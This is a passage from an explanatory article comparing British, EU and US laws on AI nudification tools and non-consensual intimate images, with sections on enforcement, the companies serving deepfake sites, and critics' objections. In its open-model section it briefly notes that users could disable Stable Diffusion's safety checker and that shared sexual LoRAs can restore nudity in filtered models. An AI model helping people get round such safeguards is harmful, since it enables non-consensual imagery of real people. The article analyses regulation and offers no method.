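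Since 29 June, the Act has also required social networks and similar services to have systems for removing intimate images within 48 hours of a report by the person shown or someone acting for them. Search engines have a corresponding duty. Services must also remove any other content they identify as "the same, or substantially the same". Perceptual hashes can help them find it. A service may refuse if it considers that the image isn't intimate or that the report didn't come from the person shown or their representative.

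If Ofcom orders a company to meet these requirements, failing to comply without a reasonable excuse is a crime. But the duty concerns images, so it would not oblige Civitai or Hugging Face to remove a model.

The planned list of non-consensual intimate images would spare people from reporting the same picture to every site. According to the *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet*, ministers must designate an organisation to run it, such as the Revenge Porn Helpline. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) says that ministers may also require internet companies to share hashes. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, says in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) that ministers can charge companies fees for the list, require them to remove the images on it, and introduce penalties of up to £3 million.

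Some AI services remain outside Britain's online safety rules. Osborne Clarke gives the example of a chatbot that communicates only with its user, does not search multiple websites and does not generate pornography. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers extend the rules to such services. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026, unless they have already presented draft regulations.

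### The EU's ban

The EU put its ban in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, and it applies from 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), Article 5(1)(ba) covers AI systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

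The law calls whoever develops a system and puts it on the market its provider. A provider breaks the ban if producing such material is the system's intended purpose, which should cover any website that advertises undressing women. A provider of a more general system breaks it if all three of these conditions hold:

- The system's design makes this material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
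- Users can produce it without "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent it and correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second and third conditions matter most for general models. By 2026 any provider of a realistic image editor could foresee that people would try to use it to undress someone in a photo. A provider can still comply by adding adequate safeguards, even if a few users occasionally get past them. Hosted services such as Gemini and ChatGPT already refuse these requests, so a competitor would struggle to argue that such safeguards are impossible.

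A business that uses somebody else's system, called a deployer, breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make this material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes purely personal use, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead.

The ban also leaves out some editing of intimate pictures of adults. A program that only brightens an existing nude does not "manipulate" it under the ban, because it neither exposes more of the body nor changes the sexual activity shown. Pictures of women in bikinis, which made up many of Grok's results, may also be outside the ban unless they show what the law considers intimate parts.

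### What the ban means for open models

The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software, but the exemption doesn't apply to prohibited practices, so publishing a system's weights does not take it outside the ban. However, the ban applies only to AI systems, and under the Act a model becomes a system only once someone adds other parts, such as an interface. The ban therefore clearly covers the provider of a nudification app, but a developer who publishes only a file of weights could argue that it has not supplied a system.

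If the ban does apply to open models, whether a model complies depends largely on how much work it takes to misuse it. The first Stable Diffusion would probably violate the ban, since it could produce nudity from the start and users could switch off its safety checker without changing the model. A model trained on well-filtered data is more likely to comply, because somebody has to train nudity back in.

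The hardest case is a filtered model for which hobbyists have already shared sexual LoRAs. Training a LoRA takes some work, but loading one takes very little, and it is unclear from the wording whose effort counts. Data filtering may be enough to protect the developer if the hobbyist's effort counts, but if an ordinary user's does, the developer could become responsible for what strangers build after the release.

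The developer of an open model can correct misuse after release only by improving the next version and asking hubs to withdraw the old one. It is unclear whether these measures are "adequate".

Model hubs are usually not the providers of the systems their users upload. The EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, protects hosts from liability for illegal content they don't know about, if they act quickly once they learn of it. As in Britain, the law is less clear when the hub also runs the tool.

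The Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the ban on the day it took effect, with comments due by 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The final guidelines could settle some of these questions for regulators, but they will not be binding, so the final decisions will rest with the courts.

### Who would pay €35 million

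The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 7 percent figure is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €700 million.

For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is whichever amount is lower, so a nudification site with a turnover of €2 million would risk a fine of at most €140,000. The rule protects start-ups from ruin over a mistake, but the headline figure therefore doesn't apply to the small companies that may run many of these sites. If authorities can find such a company, they can also order its prohibited system off the market, which could hurt it much more than the fine.

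### The American law

The United States has no comparable federal ban on the tools. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so. For a fake image of an adult, prosecutors must also show that publishing it caused harm or was intended to, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence for publishing is two years in prison for an image of an adult and three for an image of a child.

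Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Britain's requirement also covers copies that are substantially the same.

The three approaches assign responsibility quite differently.

| | British law | EU ban | Take It Down Act |
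| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer of a general open-weight model | Probably not liable, unless it supplied the model for this use | Depends on safeguards and on how easily people can misuse the model | Not covered |
| Hobbyist who shares a model trained to undress people | Liable | Liable if this counts as commercial supply of a system | Not covered |
| Hub that stores the model | Liable if it knows and does not promptly remove it | Depends mostly on the separate law on platforms | Must remove reported images, but not models |
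| Person who makes a fake nude and keeps it private | Liable under the February 2026 offence | Left to national criminal law | Not covered |

American prosecutors can also use state laws. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney, Alvin Bragg, seized the domain names of 12 websites for breaking laws against distributing non-consensual videos. Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*, reports that the sites hosted AI-generated videos of more than 1,200 people, many of them celebrities, and let users make new ones from the faces and bodies of real people.

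Seizing a domain name takes away a site's address, search ranking and incoming links, but not its files or software. The owners can start again under another name, and Bragg said his office would watch for this. He would not say whether he planned to charge anyone. The seizure took the sites offline within days, but it will probably have a lasting effect only if his office keeps finding the replacements or prosecutes the owners.

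### The first day of the EU's ban

Nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still available in the EU on the afternoon of 2 December, according to research that Green members of the European Parliament had commissioned, reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, including over six million from the EU, according to figures from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation.

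A check on the ban's first day showed that few of these sites had stopped voluntarily, although their owners had known for months that the ban was coming. It was too early to show whether the ban will work, since regulators had had no time to investigate. A European court could easily act against the one site that apparently did stop. The EU accounts for only about a sixth of the visits, so a site that blocked users there could keep most of its audience.

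Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". National authorities share responsibility for enforcement, and some of them are very new. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, had set up its AI Office only five months earlier.

The Commission has started with the large companies through which people find these tools. It sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information about what they are doing to stop the tools from spreading. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), the questions are about how the apps reach users through the companies' platforms. These companies are much easier to identify than the owner of an anonymous website, and a nudification business could lose many of its customers if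 it can no longer use an app store or advertise.

### The companies that keep the sites running

In September 2026 Sarah Morgan, Hany Farid and Sophie Nightingale published a study of the ordinary services that deepfake sites depend on. According to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026), they checked 400 web addresses in February and March and found 88 sites with non-consensual AI images, 38 of them dedicated to such images. They then used web-analysis tools to identify the companies serving each site.

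| Service to the 38 dedicated sites | Most common company | Times identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting | Cloudflare | 33 of 43 |
| Domain-name system, which directs a web address to a site | Cloudflare | 34 of 39 |
| Security certificates | Google | 31 of the 38 sites |
| Advertising | Google | 20 of 40 |
| Email | Proton Mail | 6 of 19 |

Most of the totals differ from 38 because a site can use several companies for one purpose, and because the tools could not identify every service. The hosting figure may count Cloudflare as the host of sites whose files another company stores, because Cloudflare's network often sits between visitors and a site's own server. Cloudflare also obtains certificates for its customers automatically, some from Google, so Google did not necessarily make a separate decision about each of the 31 sites.

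Even so, the results suggest that a few companies could make these sites far harder to run, much as card processors forced Civitai to change its rules. Advertising may be the best place to start, because it earns the sites money and Google already prohibits ads on sexually explicit pages. Google said it could not investigate the claims without the names of the sites. Cloudflare and Proton did not respond to 404 Media's questions.

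Cloudflare appears to treat different kinds of abuse differently. For the first half of 2025, it reported 1,475 terminations involving child sexual abuse material and, in a separate category, no voluntary terminations of domains. The new British offence may not change this much. A company that stores the original file must act as soon as it knows what the file is, but a company that only keeps temporary copies to speed up delivery must act once it knows that the original is gone or that a court or public authority has ordered its removal.

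The study has limits as a guide to the new laws. The researchers collected their data before the tool bans took effect, so it provides a baseline for measuring enforcement. They also looked for sites that displayed fake images of recognisable celebrities, and not all such sites offer a tool. They found 34 of the 38 sites in the first two pages of Google results by searching for the sites' names or addresses, which does not show what someone would find by searching for a victim's name.

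### Objections to the new laws

Critics can fairly call the standards vague. A developer cannot look up which steps are "reasonable", yet in Britain an accused person must prove they took all of them or risk prison. In the EU, providers had to comply before the Commission had finished explaining what the ban meant. Unlike large companies, university groups and hobbyists usually can't pay lawyers to advise them on this.

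The main reply is that a fixed list of safeguards would quickly become outdated. If lawmakers had written one in 2022, it might have required a safety checker like Stable Diffusion's, which cannot detect consent. Courts also apply reasonableness standards in many other areas of law. These are good reasons for flexible wording, but regulators could still publish examples of safeguards they consider adequate, especially for open models.

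Critics also worry that these laws could restrict lawful adult expression. Sex workers have criticised the same British Act for its separate offences on certain kinds of pornography. IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026) reports that platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews, and that creators fear the law could criminalise consensual material. Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have warned that people could misuse the Take It Down Act to remove lawful material, because its 48-hour deadline leaves little time to check a request. Supporters answer that an intimate image can spread very widely in two days.

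The tool bans are more carefully targeted. Neither Britain's offence on nudification tools nor the EU's ban on non-consensual images covers sexual pictures of invented adults. But a developer may comply by removing a model's ability to generate nudity, which would affect lawful images too. Hosted services can instead block only sexual edits of real photographs, but developers of open-weight models have fewer options.

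AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that campaigned for rules on sexual deepfakes, argues that open-source AI can include safeguards like those of hosted services, but acknowledges that nobody can guarantee them with absolute certainty. The EU's final wording requires less than certainty, so a developer who filters the training data, removes concepts and tests the result has a reasonable case that its safeguards are adequate. The documents for most of the ten open video model families described nothing close to these measures.

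The laws will burden careful developers more than careless ones if regulators pursue only companies with a European office and a published safety policy, because someone who anonymously uploads an unfiltered model has little to fear from a fine. Hubs could reduce this imbalance by asking for evidence of safeguards before they host or run a realistic image model, but they would have to avoid shutting out small developers who cannot afford extensive tests.
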